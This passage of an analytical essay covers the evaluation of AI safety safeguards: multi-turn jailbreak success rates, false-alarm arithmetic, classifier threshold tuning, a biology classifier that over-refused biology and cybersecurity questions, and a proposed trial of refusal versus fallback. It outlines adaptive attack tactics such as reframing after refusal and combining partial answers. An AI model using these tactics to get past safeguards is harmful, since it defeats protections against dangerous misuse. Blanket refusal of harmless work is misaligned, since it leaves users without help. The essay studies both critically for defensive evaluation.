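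In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two kinds of test on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt, for example by reframing a request after a refusal. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations. The figures were 2.2% and 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

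The models also ranked differently in conversations than on single prompts. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of successful conversational attacks, at 7.9%, although GPT-5.4 ranked above it on single prompts. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on, so a provider should test the exact configuration it sells.

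Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add, so their percentages don't apply to a staged system. A staged system needs long tests even more, because its response depends on what happened earlier. The attacker should be able to edit the flagged message, switch back to the stronger model, open a new session and combine the partial answers. Graders should then judge everything the attacker has collected.

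Tests of harmless conversations also need to continue well past the flagged question to measure how much any restriction that stays in force hinders the user afterwards.

### What small error rates add up to

An agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, the chance that 300 independent calls all get through is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. So about 26% of harmless runs of that length will be interrupted at least once. Reducing that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 30,000 calls.

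How much an interruption disrupts the user's work depends on the stage. Ending the run on call 290 may lose the user nearly all the work, while running a second check may delay them by only a few seconds.

False alarms also cluster, because an agent may reread the file that caused the first one. If they always came in groups of ten at the same overall rate, only about 3% of runs would have any, but each of those runs would have ten. The provider should count affected runs as well as affected calls.

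Showing that failures are rare takes more tests than people tend to expect. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of harmful requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So about 300 tests on harmful requests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the safeguard fails once, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 473 tests in total.

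Several models in Weidener and colleagues' study refused all 75 attempts with the explicitly harmful prompts. By the same arithmetic, this shows only that they fail less than about 4% of the time. Even that claim is too strong, because the 75 attempts were five repeats of 15 prompts and so were not independent tests. Three hundred rewordings of one attack would not be independent either. The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for a different kind.

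The requirement applies separately to each topic and stage. A system that must meet the 1% limit at three stages on five topics needs about 4,500 tests, and changing one classifier makes some of those tests outdated.

### Moving a threshold

Reviewing ordinary traffic rarely finds the harmful requests that a check missed. In the earlier example, 10 million requests included 100 harmful ones, and the first check missed five of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 0.5% chance of finding even one of the five. The provider therefore has to estimate misses from harmful test requests that it writes or commissions, and false alarms from real harmless traffic.

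Suppose a classifier sends flagged requests to the middle stage from that example. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 1% of harmless requests and misses 9 of 300 harmful test requests. At 0.7, it flags 0.2% and misses 18. Over 10 million requests, the higher threshold flags about 80,000 fewer harmless requests and misses about three more harmful ones. With the earlier loss values, it avoids 16,000 units of loss and adds 2,700, where a unit is the loss from refusing one harmless request.

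Because the estimate rests on only nine extra misses, the true increase in the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, the loss is only about 5,100 units, so the higher threshold is still better. But if harmful answers are ten times worse than the example assumes, the expected loss is 27,000 units and the lower threshold is better. A better estimate of the harm would therefore help more here than further tests.

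The provider should keep a second set of tests that it never uses to choose the threshold, because a threshold tuned to one set will usually do worse on another. It can then run the new threshold silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did with its probe, before using it to restrict anyone.

### The biology classifier on Fable 5

A provider can do much of this testing and tuning while publishing only part of the results, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier for Fable 5. The launch version was deliberately very broad, yet fewer than 5% of all sessions included a fallback.

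That average is a poor measure of how often biologists are flagged. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifier flagged all of them, those flags would add only three percentage points to the average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Weidener and colleagues' prompts about human proteins would have made a good outside test of harmless requests, but they ran their tests in May, before the launch.

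Individual complaints are weaker evidence because they can help engineers find a fault but can't show how common it is. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable had switched models in Claude Code.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should flag and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

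The resulting 85% drop in biology fallbacks most helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and gave clinicians some help too. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks requests that resemble dangerous ones even though they are very probably harmless.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish the share of harmful requests that either version missed. That share can't be inferred from the 85% figure, which would be about the same even if the new classifier missed half of the harmful requests that the old one caught. In the earlier example, the first check flagged about 50,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. If a new version flagged 7,500 harmless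 requests and all 95 harmful ones, the number of flags would fall by 84.8%. If it flagged the same 7,500 harmless requests but only 48 of the harmful ones, the number would fall by 84.9%.

Anthropic attributes the change partly to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible, given the new rules and training data, but raising the threshold alone would also have reduced fallbacks. Anthropic could settle the question by running both versions on the same harmful prompts and publishing their miss rates, without revealing the prompts.

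In late July, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. But Anthropic announced the new classifier nine days later, so the result applies to the old one.

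Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for each new model, including the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's biological safeguards. For Gemini 4 Neon in late 2026, that chance was 6.2%, which implies about a 47% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A testing schedule based on model releases can miss a classifier update made between releases, so anyone relying on such a result should check whether the safeguards have changed since the test.

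### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals survive common methods of attack. One of the public tests is based on *FORTRESS* (2025), for which experts wrote attack prompts about weapons, terrorism and similar subjects and paired each with a harmless prompt.

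The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This is fairer than a refusal rate alone, but systems with very different rates can still get the same score. If refusals had twice the weight, a system that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would one that refused 88% and answered 94%. A school might prefer the first and a hospital the second, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately.

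Artificial Analysis distinguishes blocks by the API from refusals by the model. This matters to an operator because a provider can change an API block overnight, while a model's own refusals come from its training. If two systems have the same refusal rate, the rate is likely to change more from month to month for the one that relies on API blocks.

The index also tests open and closed models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services, with whatever safeguards those services apply, and runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to represent a determined attacker, who can download an open model and leave the classifier out, but the results are a poor guide for a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own classifier.

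The index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. Refusal is usually right for those harms, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system handles the dual-use requests for which partial measures exist. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

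### When a weaker model answers the test

Fallback caused trouble even for evaluators measuring ability instead of safety. When they tested Fable 5, some answers came from Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the answer didn't show the switch, so evaluators had to search a separate log to find out which model had responded.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how two evaluators scored tasks on which Fable fell back to Opus. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general ability index and included Opus's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second by the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second. The gap implies that Opus correctly answered more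 than a third of the test.

Across Vals AI's whole index, the same choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Fallback hardly mattered for a law firm but mattered a lot for a chemistry department, and an operator who read only the overall score would miss that difference.

Results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, were harder to interpret because the model could change in the middle of a task. The system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus took over. We can't tell how much of this gap the switch caused, because the science tasks that triggered it may have been harder to begin with. Running both models on the same flagged tasks would give a better comparison, but that requires access to an unrestricted version of Fable.

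The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have meant handing over its private questions. The rule, a safeguard against misuse across many requests, prevented an independent test.

According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing program Inspect, a refusal normally scores zero and can't be told apart from a real failure. Testers can make Inspect report an error instead. If they turn fallback on, Inspect records which model wrote each reply and how many fallbacks each task involved. *Fallbacks* also says the API doesn't report the flag's category when a fallback answers, but Anthropic's sample response includes one, so testers who need the category should check the raw response.

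A useful report on a system that falls back to a weaker model would give the share of tasks that switched, the score with the weaker model's answers included, and the score with refusals counted as failures. It should also give the date, because the provider can retune the classifier at any time. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use.

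### An experiment to compare the stages

The comparisons so far involve different models, requests or years. OpenAI held the model nearly constant in its controlled test of safe completions, but it graded answers to fixed prompts and didn't track what users did next. A provider with enough traffic could compare the stages directly by randomly assigning flagged users to refusal, fallback or narrowing.

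The experiment should include only requests in the doubtful range, where the provider would consider all three responses acceptable. It should exclude people in crisis and anyone whose request a second check confirms as dangerous. Each user should stay in the same group for the whole trial. If the assignment changed with every request, an attacker could resend a question until it reached the most generous group, and nobody could tell which response had made a user leave. All three groups should get equally clear notices so that differences in clarity don't affect the results.

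The main outcome for harmless users would be the share who still have no usable answer after a day. Graders would judge this from a sample of conversations, with the users' consent. The provider would also record how long users took to recover, how often they reworded the request and how many stopped using the service within a month. It must count everyone assigned to each response, including people who left at once, because excluding them would make the most irritating response appear to have the most satisfied users.

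Suppose 30% of users have no usable answer after fallback and 27% have none after narrowing. A trial that allows for three comparisons between groups needs about 6,100 users per group, or 18,300 in total, to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. If the provider only needs to detect differences of at least five percentage points, such as 30% against 25%, about 2,150 users per group are enough.

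The provider can't settle the question about harm using ordinary traffic. If 0.19% of flagged requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, each group of 6,100 would include about 12 harmful users, and the provider wouldn't know which ones. It would have to hire attackers, assign them to the same three groups and give each the same number of hours. To distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one, it would need about 340 independent attack tasks per group. For the most dangerous subjects, the attackers could pursue harmless stand-ins that the classifier treats as restricted.

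A small laboratory test with full help would supply the remaining baseline. The results might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| Response | Harmless users with no usable answer | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 10% | 84% |
| Narrowing | 27% | 20% |
| Fallback | 30% | 10% |
| Refusal | 60% | 4% |

Moving from full help to refusal lowers usefulness by 50 points and successful attacks by 80 points. Narrowing loses 34% of that usefulness and lets through 20% of the attacks that refusal would prevent, so the two shares add up to 0.54. Fallback loses 40% and lets through 7.5%, which add up to about 0.48. Both stages would be worth having under the earlier condition, since both sums are below 1. The provider could publish such a table for each topic without disclosing any prompts.
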